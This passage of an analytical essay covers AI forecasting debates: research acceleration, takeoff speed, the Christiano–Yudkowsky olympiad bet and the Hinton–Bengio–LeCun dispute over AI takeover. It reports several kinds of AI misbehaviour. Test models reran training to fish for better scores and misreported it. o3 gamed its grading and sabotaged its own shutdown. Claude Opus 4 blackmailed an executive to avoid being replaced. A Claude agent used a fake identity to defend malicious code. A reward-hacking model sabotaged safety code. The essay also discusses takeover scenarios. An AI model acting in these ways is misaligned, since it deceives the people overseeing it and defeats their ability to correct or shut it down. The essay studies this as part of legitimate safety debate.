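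This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's decision to treat economic effects as a separate question. It doesn't show that their answer is right, because economists have never observed an economy in which machines can do most of the work. It also doesn't settle the argument between Lifland and Erdil, which is largely about when the machines will arrive. Erdil and Narayanan both have "long timelines", but for almost opposite reasons. Erdil expects the machines later than Lifland does but thinks their effects could be enormous. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave about even odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

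### Can AI research speed itself up?

Slow adoption matters least inside AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. The *AI 2027* forecast depends on what happens there. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of their original scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

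They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic also required METR to remove some of the evidence from its report, and Naam calls the redacted parts the most compelling. Outsiders therefore can't properly check the estimate that changed the forecast most. If progress had sped up by 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

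Even a correct estimate of today's speed-up leaves open how far it can go. AI research needs ideas and code, but it also needs experiments, which use up scarce computing power. Ho and Whitfill, two researchers at Epoch AI, ask how much progress would accelerate with a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researchers. The answer depends heavily on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labor $L$ and computing power $C$ are equally important, and that more of one can always make up for less of the other, so that the rate of progress is

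$$R=\sqrt{L\times C}.$$

Multiplying labor by a million, with no more computing power, makes progress 1,000 times faster. But if instead every advance takes a month of thinking followed by a month of experiments that nobody can shorten, the extra labor removes only the month of thinking, so progress is just twice as fast.

In both models, labor and experiments matter equally today, and current data can't easily distinguish the two models. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it. Lifland's forecasts depend on something closer to the first model, while Erdil's doubts fit the second better. The calculation also assumes that the AIs have good ideas about what to try.

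Epoch AI tested this directly in October 2026. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyze the results. They compared the models' methods with one in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

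Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. This fell to 15 percent after Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and excluded gains that came from outside the method. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A company using these models would have had to check every result by hand.

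Newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it, while Fable 5.1 tried to use the method and gave up. Neither matched the original result, so the models also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

The test covers only one invention, and it compares the models with a human success good enough to publish. Most human researchers with the same chips might also have failed. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with one part of Lifland and colleagues' analysis. When they adjusted their model to fit METR's estimate, AI's research taste in the median run had already reached that of a median human researcher by September.

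Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter reaches a conclusion similar to Owen and Bye's. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents can make progress when success is easy to verify, but argues that in much AI research it isn't. In two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally posed the questions rejected both results.

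AI can speed up research considerably without being able to do it alone. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave researchers eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The task had a clear measure of success, and the study compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But a company could keep getting faster this way while its staff still chose the questions and caught the false results.

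Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is specific enough to be proved wrong. They define such a researcher as a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. If the leading companies still depend on their researchers' judgment at the end of 2027, and nobody has substantially slowed development, their forecast will have been wrong about the date, however long the time horizon is by then.

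## Yudkowsky and Christiano on a sudden or gradual passage through human level

People who agree on when machines will match human researchers can still disagree about how long the machines will stay near that level. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it "takeoff". The best-known argument about its speed is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend. They debated online in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the discussion that November. Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly normal until AI suddenly ended it, whereas Christiano thought AI would probably transform the economy over several years first.

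### Doubling in four years, then in one

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in 25 years takes steady growth of 2.8 percent a year, doubling in four years takes 19 percent, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent.

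Here are two invented paths, both starting from an output of 100:

| Year | Slow takeoff: growth | Slow takeoff: output | Fast takeoff: growth | Fast takeoff: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 113 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 136 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 163 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 30% | 212 | 10% | 124 |
| 6 | 100% | 424 | 100% | 248 |

On the slow path, output doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, then doubles again in year 6. On the fast path, output grows by only a fifth over those four years.

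Even on the slow path, the world economy takes only five years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year, and it has never grown by anything close to 19 percent a year. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model is the subject of *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, thinks "slow" is the wrong word. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

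Yudkowsky disliked measuring takeoff by economic output. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone, so no economist would ever record explosive growth. He would accept the definition only if an AI consuming the solar system counted as output.

### Chimpanzees and reactors

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the technology in human brains but not even 10 percent of our effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet people with the same kind of brain went on to build nuclear plants. He infers that some fairly small change must be enough to make a chimpanzee-like mind far more general, since evolution adds only a few genes at a time. If AI researchers found a similar change, they could run the result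 on a hundred times as many chips, which evolution couldn't do with brains.

Alexander converts this to the timescale of AI research. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the decades since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. Alexander admits the comparison is very forced.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is $k$ times as large as the one before, then after $n$ generations the original $N_0$ neutrons have become

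$$N_n=N_0k^n.$$

A reactor that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 after 10,000 generations if $k$ is 0.999, but about 22 billion if $k$ is 1.001. Yudkowsky thought AI could have a similar threshold, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

The reactor shows that a tiny change in a cause can have an enormous effect, but the speed also depends on how long a generation lasts, which for neutrons is a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI self-improvement took a month, a factor of 1.001 per round would take 58 years to produce a doubling. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if the rounds are very short or the factor quickly rises well above 1.

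Steady progress can also look sudden to people who see only its effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Yudkowsky gives two further reasons to expect surprises. Regulators may keep useful AI off the market, so AI could end the world before most people can buy a self-driving car. Also, an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to behave well until it can hide everything.

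### Profitable weaker systems

Christiano (2018), in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, rests his basic argument on two claims, that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". He thought this reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. The weaker version should appear early because people can profit from building it. If somebody can raise a given sum to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world, and collecting the profits.

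He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI can double its abilities in ten seconds, there should be one that takes a year, and that is already fast enough to overtake human researchers. At some point AI would make AI research as a whole go twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to

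$$6+3+1.5+\dots=12\text{ months}.$$

Christiano's gradual takeoff therefore also ends in an explosion, but people can see it coming.

Yudkowsky offered DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example of a jump. Christiano replied that large jumps happen when a big laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected that by the time AI became dangerous, companies would be investing trillions of dollars in it and would already have made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear reactor were odd prototypes on the edges of large fields, and that companies could spend trillions on AI and still miss the idea that matters.

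They also disagreed about what chimpanzees show. Christiano pointed out that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap once it sets one up, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake. Ngo criticizes Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but he moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

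Christiano's argument seems stronger. As Yudkowsky says, evolution shows that a small change can produce a large gain in generality, but companies testing every new model for usefulness might still see signs of the gain beforehand. Yudkowsky is right, though, that Christiano had not shown that the intermediate systems would last for years rather than weeks.

### Warning and practice

Both men expected AI to go beyond the human level. Christiano expected it to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, matching people at different times in different fields. He guessed that once its work was comparable to people's, it would take about a year to become twice as impactful. "Human-level" would then describe a period of a few years, with progress uneven across fields. On Yudkowsky's view, the term hardly describes a stage at all, because the first truly general machine might already have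 abilities far beyond any person's, such as fast calculation and access to its own code.

Alexander describes how the two scenarios would differ in practice. In a slow takeoff, the danger becomes obvious before it is overwhelming. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to act, but no single group controls what happens. In a fast takeoff, most people still think transformative AI is decades away when it arrives. Safety methods have to work the first time, without practice on similar systems, although whoever builds the first such machine could apply them without persuading anyone else.

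Yudkowsky doubted that more warning would help much. He thought governments' slow response to Covid showed how little people do with the time they have. He also thought people could draw the wrong lesson from weaker systems. If an AI learned to avoid behavior that its operators would notice and dislike, the operators would probably congratulate themselves on how good it was.

Yudkowsky replied to a scenario in which AI first doubles the world economy over four years with "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." One reader objected that he was treating the speed of takeoff and the danger of extinction as one question. The objection is fair, and it is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of assuming that a gradual takeoff must be safe.

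### The olympiad bet

Christiano wanted to bet on almost anything, so that neither man could later claim that events had proved him right. They struggled to find a bet, because both would predict the next few years by extending current trends, and Yudkowsky could not collect on a prediction that the world would end suddenly. In the comments they found one clear disagreement, about how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Christiano first put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 below 4 percent, then doubled his figure after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

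Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, sets out the terms:

- An AI that developers built before the contest has to be able to win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 olympiad, under set time limits. Yudkowsky's prediction didn't require them to release it publicly.
- Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.
- Christiano separately gave less than 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests. This normally meant problem six, with exceptions for certain types of problem.
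- The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit" for Yudkowsky if AI won gold, and about an eighth of a bit for Christiano if it didn't.

In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, says that its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Just before the results came out, evidently it was Christiano who promised, in a statement on a copy of the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, to concede after a credible announcement that an AI had fully solved enough problems. A commenter on the original post reports that the market resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result.

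Yudkowsky won, but OpenAI's model could not solve problem six, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Christiano had said in advance that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and without solving the hardest problems.

### What one surprise is worth

Let $Y$ be the hypothesis that Yudkowsky's picture is right, $C$ that Christiano's is, and $G$ a gold medal by 2025. If the two men's probabilities really follow from their pictures, then

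$$\frac{P(Y\mid G)}{P(C\mid G)}=\frac{P(Y)}{P(C)}\times\frac{0.16}{0.08}.$$

The medal doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, which is one bit of evidence. Someone who had given his picture a 30 percent chance should now give it about 46 percent. Without a medal, the odds would have moved toward Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

Christiano had planned to revise his estimates even more. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent.

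But the two men's probabilities did not come from their theories of takeoff. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extend, so the result had little to do with whether progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields. One commenter thought the medal should shift the odds by a factor of about 1.05, which would raise a 30 percent probability to only 31 percent. Christiano largely agreed that doubling the odds was too much to recommend to other people.

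OpenAI's olympiad effort resembled one of Yudkowsky's odd prototypes in that a three-person team prepared for the contest in two months, but the team used general-purpose methods at one of the best-funded AI companies. AI had also reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, and Epoch AI had warned before the contest, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, that the baseline was high. OpenAI described models progressing in regular steps, from problems that take top humans about 0.1 minutes to ones that take 1, 10 and then 100 minutes. The medal was therefore good evidence that Christiano had underestimated the pace of progress, but it only weakly supported the idea of a jump.

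### Gradual machines, sudden economics

Much of what has happened since 2021 looks like what Christiano predicted. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before anything catastrophic happened. He suggested that income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. That would have reached at most $160 million by 2025, a tiny fraction of what the leading AI companies were earning by then, though much of their revenue came from products other than coding tools. Weaker systems became profitable first, and apparently much faster than he guessed.

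AI's progress through the human range has also been slow and uneven, as Christiano predicted. Models can prove famous theorems but still fail most long freelance projects. METR estimates that Anthropic's recent acceleration has brought it close to the first doubling of research speed that he described.

Yudkowsky can reply that none of this contradicts him. In 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a big deal within ten years without becoming AGI in his sense. That makes his picture hard to refute, but he also deserves little credit for what has happened so far. Christiano has made some clear mistakes as well. For example, he expected the chipmaker Nvidia to fall behind other companies that profit from AI, but it became the most valuable company in the world.

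Christiano's view is weakest on world output. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and output doubles over the following year. For this to be a slow takeoff, output would have to double between late 2023 and late 2027, and it has grown far more slowly than that. The takeoff would be fast by his definition, even though people would have used increasingly capable AI for years beforehand. Christiano expected the economy to grow in step with AI capabilities, while Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to hold it back.

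Weaker systems have also shown the kind of warning signs that Christiano expects. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent used a fake identity to argue that the code was reasonable. Researchers could study this behavior in a model they could still stop, but it is unclear whether companies will slow down because of it.

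### "High risk" within three years

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from November 9 to 11, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

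Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he did not equate takeover with extinction. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Wells's subtitle restates this as "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below 50 percent.

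A week later he gave shorter-term figures to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if companies go at full speed. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless they slow down. These numbers fit the coin flip reasonably well, since a constant risk of about 21 percent a year compounds to 50 percent over three years.

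His reasons included that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for wanting to help people, that models are learning to game the grading, and that progress has been faster than he expected. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited METR's findings and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. He expects AI itself to speed up progress further, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026).

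He thinks weak security makes this worse. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slowed down because its models were becoming dangerous, a rival country could steal its models or methods and move ahead. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which could take six to twelve months. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes the scenario that worries him, in which a group of AI agents takes control of the company that built them, spreads billions of copies across the internet and overthrows the US government.

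Christiano has changed his mind mainly about the date of takeoff and has not adopted Yudkowsky's view of it. His 2021 model already allowed research to accelerate without limit within about a year of the first doubling, and he now thinks the first doubling may be here.

Yudkowsky's view of the danger has changed less. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control, but he hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected that even developers who recognized the warning signs and stopped to fix their AI would fail, and that if they held back, someone else would build it anyway.

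## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on whether human-level AI threatens humanity

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, disagree about whether AI could take control of the world from people, which Yudkowsky and Christiano both think is possible. Hinton and Bengio have warned since 2023 that advanced AI could escape human control, while LeCun thinks such fears are overstated. All three expect machines to match people in every intellectual field at some point, but they disagree about what those machines would try to do and whether people could stop them.

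### Hinton on copies and subgoals

Hinton thinks digital machines will overtake people partly because they can share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in numbers called weights, and developers can run many identical copies. If $n$ copies study different material, copy $i$ works out a change $g_i$ that would improve its weights $w$. Every copy can then adopt the average change:

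$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i.$$

Each copy now benefits from what all the others studied. People can't merge their brains this way and have to teach one another by talking, which is far slower. Hinton has compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. The comparison describes training well but fits everyday use less well, because most models don't change their weights after a conversation.

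The rest of his argument explains why such machines might take control:

1. People will give AI systems goals and let them choose how to pursue them.
2. A system that can plan will set itself subgoals.
3. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful subgoals for almost any goal.
4. A machine much more intelligent than people could persuade or outwit anyone who tried to stop it.
5. Unless it cares about people, it may therefore take control from them.

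Hinton gave his version of the third premise at a conference in August 2025, as quoted by Dataconomy: "One is to stay alive… (and) the other subgoal is to get more control." A machine could have both subgoals without fearing death or enjoying power, because they help it complete other tasks. An assistant that has to book a flight can't finish the job if somebody switches it off, and the job is easier with access to a credit card.

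Hinton doubts that people can keep dominating machines more intelligent than themselves, so he proposes giving the machines something like "maternal instincts". Developers would need considerable control over a machine's motives to do this, and his argument gives reasons to doubt they have it. But they would need that control only while the machine was still too weak to resist.

### Bengio on AI without goals

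Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), but they emphasize how companies train AI more. Developers train models to imitate people, who want to survive, and then reward the models for success. A capable agent may find that it can get more reward by tampering with the scoring than by doing the task. If it gained control of its own reward, it would have a reason to stop people from taking that control back.

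They conclude that the dangerous combination is intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. Hinton would change the goals. Bengio would rather build a "Scientist AI" that has none and only works out how the world is likely to behave. It would consider many theories at once and weigh each by how well it fits the data $D$. Its estimate of the chance that an action $a$ would cause harm is then

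$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for each theory in turn. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 percent and implies a 0.1 percent chance of harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 10 percent and implies a 30 percent chance. The combined risk is about 3.1 percent. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would report 0.1 percent and miss nearly all of the danger.

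Such a system could help scientists and also act as a guardrail, blocking any action by another AI if the action's estimated risk was above a set limit. In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

Bengio's proposal has two difficulties. Customers want AI that does things, so a company that sold only predictions might lose customers to one that sold agents. And somebody could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. So even if the design is safe in itself, it might not make the world safe unless governments or companies also restrict what people build with it.

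### LeCun on drives and limits

LeCun's case has several separate parts:

1. The urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence.
2. Machines don't evolve as animals do, so they will lack this urge unless somebody builds it in.
3. Developers can build in objectives and limits that the machine can't change.
4. AI will improve gradually, so people can correct mistakes on the way.
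5. If somebody does build a harmful AI, other people will have AI at least as good to defend themselves.

He made the first two points with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), where they wrote that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. The third is part of the design he proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A machine of this kind uses its world model to predict the state $\hat s(a)$ that would follow from each possible plan $a$, and it chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

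$$a^*=\arg\min_a\Bigl[C(\hat s(a))+\sum_k G_k(\hat s(a))\Bigr].$$

$C$ measures how far the result falls short of the task, and each $G_k$ is a penalty for breaking a limit, such as hurting someone. Suppose a robot can fetch coffee in 20 seconds by pushing through a crowd or in 30 by going around it. If each second adds 1 to the total and pushing people adds 100, the totals are 120 and 30, so the robot goes around.

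The limits work only if the robot predicts the harm and its designers thought to penalize it. If a child is standing behind a curtain and the robot doesn't expect anyone there, the predicted penalty for going through the curtain is zero. LeCun accepts that designing good limits will take work, but he compares it to the ordinary engineering that made jet engines reliable.

*Why They Disagree* includes LeCun's fourth and fifth points in its analysis of podcast interviews. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead for long.

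In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun compared future AI systems to research assistants. Even if they are better than us at solving problems, he said, "we will still be their boss." People do manage employees more intelligent than themselves, but employers can fire those employees and courts can punish them. The comparison doesn't show what would give people similar power over a machine that could copy itself elsewhere.

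### What the percentages refer to

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20 percent | Human extinction within thirty years |
| Hinton | 2025 | 10–20 percent | AI will "take over" |
| Bengio | July 2023 | About 20 percent | A catastrophe |
| LeCun | Reported September 2026 | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" |

Hinton gave the first estimate to the BBC, and Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes the second. A takeover might not kill everyone, so the two estimates agree exactly only if he thinks nearly every takeover would lead to extinction. He probably uses the range loosely. He called it "just a wild guess". He later told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is expressing a gut feeling, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

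Bengio explained to the Australian broadcaster ABC how he got his figure. He gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. He thought our defenses might hold about half the time. These numbers give 20 percent if the middle one is about 80 percent:

$$0.5\times0.8\times0.5=0.2.$$

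His estimate includes deliberate misuse by people, which Hinton's takeover figure presumably leaves out.

LeCun's comparison is hard to turn into a number because people also disagree about how likely nuclear war is. Someone who put the chance of nuclear holocaust at 10 percent could accept the comparison and still put the chance of AI doom at 1 percent. In 2025 Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. If LeCun's own estimate is close to 1 percent, he and Bengio could agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do.

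### Control as an end or as a means

LeCun's point about evolution is a good reply to people who think a machine will want power for its own sake, but Hinton instead claims that a machine will seek control as a means to whatever goal it has. This requires only the ability to plan, not an inherited desire to dominate like the one chimpanzees may have. A chess program, for example, captures pieces because doing so helps it win.

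The disagreement therefore depends on LeCun's third premise. He could grant that control is useful for most goals and still say that a machine won't seek it if every plan that involves resisting its operators carries too high a penalty. Hinton and Bengio doubt that anyone can specify such limits fully enough, or make a very capable machine keep to what the designers meant.

They also differ over how many mistakes people can safely make. Engineers can fix a flawed limit if it causes a small accident, as they did with jet engines, but they may not get the chance if it lets a machine take control. *Why They Disagree* finds the same disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether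 people could recover from failures.

### Models that cheat and resist

Experiments since 2025 test part of this dispute, because they put models in situations where misbehaving would help them reach a goal.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 gamed its tests. In one test, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it found and returned the answer that the grading software had already calculated, and it disabled part of the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behavior, it answered no every time.

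In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. Explicit instructions against such behavior made it less common but didn't stop it. In a separate version, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it stated the situation was real and about 7 percent of those where it stated it was in a test.

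Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave o3 a series of simple math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the last one. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told the model clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, it stopped resisting.

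Hinton can cite the first two experiments as support for his third premise. Nobody programmed o3 or Claude to value survival or control, but both sometimes acted to keep running or to get a better score. Bengio can add that he would expect a system that developers train by rewarding success to cheat on a test. LeCun can reply that Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result supports him, because o3 had two conflicting instructions and behaved well once someone ranked them. Most of the scenarios were also artificial, and nobody was hurt.

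LeCun can also argue, as Hinton and Bengio can't, that the experiments show what is wrong with language models. He expects a machine with built-in objectives and a proper world model to behave differently. He thinks large language models are a poor design and has long said that they are not controllable. They also learn from human writing, and Bengio himself suggests they may pick up our evolved drives from it.

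This reply answers the blackmail better than the cheating. Models might learn blackmail from stories, but a model that games its grading has found a way to satisfy the measure without doing what its designers wanted. The costs in LeCun's design are also measures, and a machine that searches hard for the lowest-cost plan might find ways to satisfy them that its designers didn't want. Nobody has built his design or Bengio's Scientist AI at a scale where researchers could check.

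A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code meant for AI safety research in 12 percent of tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating but mostly stopped the other misbehavior. Hinton and Bengio can stress that nobody had trained the model to sabotage anything, while LeCun can stress that the researchers found a simple remedy.

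The evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a Claude agent invented a false identity to defend its malicious code, which is closer to the manipulation Hinton fears than copying an answer is. However, OpenAI reported far fewer bad outcomes from GPT-6 Astra than from its predecessor on tasks designed to provoke them, as we would expect if LeCun is right that engineers can fix problems as they arise. But engineers can fix only the problems they notice, and problems are harder to notice when a model behaves better because it thinks someone is testing it.

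Overall, the experiments count against LeCun's second premise, at least for language models, because systems can resist control even if nobody built in a drive to do so. They don't establish that this behavior will persist in more capable systems or that engineers can't remove it. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

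### Danger below human level

Hinton and Bengio mostly discuss machines at or above the human level. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could cause human extinction without reaching that level. They replace the idea of human-level AI with "prepotent" AI, whose effects on the world must be at least as large as those of humanity so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those effects must also be impossible for any group of people to stop or reverse, even if everyone agreed to try.

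They list three abilities that might each be enough:

- **Technological autonomy:** doing science and engineering better than all the world's top experts together.
- **Replication speed:** making copies and using up resources faster than people can respond.
- **Social acumen:** persuading nations to give up control of their resources.

Their main example for the second is a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any ordinary sense. The virus only has to solve one narrow problem, getting past the immune system.

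Prepotent AI wouldn't have to kill everyone, but Critch and Krueger think it probably would unless its developers took great care. People need a narrow range of temperatures, air they can breathe, clean water and complex food, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Each particular way of ruining these conditions may be unlikely, but there are many of them. If there were 20 independent ways and each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be

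$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that the AI isn't trying to keep people alive.

The argument is right that "human-level" is a poor threshold for danger, but only two of the three abilities fall below it. A machine that outdoes all the world's scientists together would exceed most definitions of AGI. The virus is a better example, though people have defeated many viruses by studying them and changing their behavior. People could respond to a narrow machine that copied itself quickly in the same way, which is LeCun's point about countermeasures, so the machine would have to win before they adapted. Reaching human level matters because a machine with general intelligence could adapt too, which would remove one of our main advantages.

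A single machine with a typical adult's abilities would threaten humanity no more than a typical adult does. Hinton's worry depends on the advantages digital machines have over people, such as running as thousands of copies that share what they learn. A definition that compares one machine with one person leaves these advantages out, so a machine that only just meets it could be harmless alone but dangerous in large numbers.

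### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics to test whether discussion could resolve their disagreement about the danger. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields.

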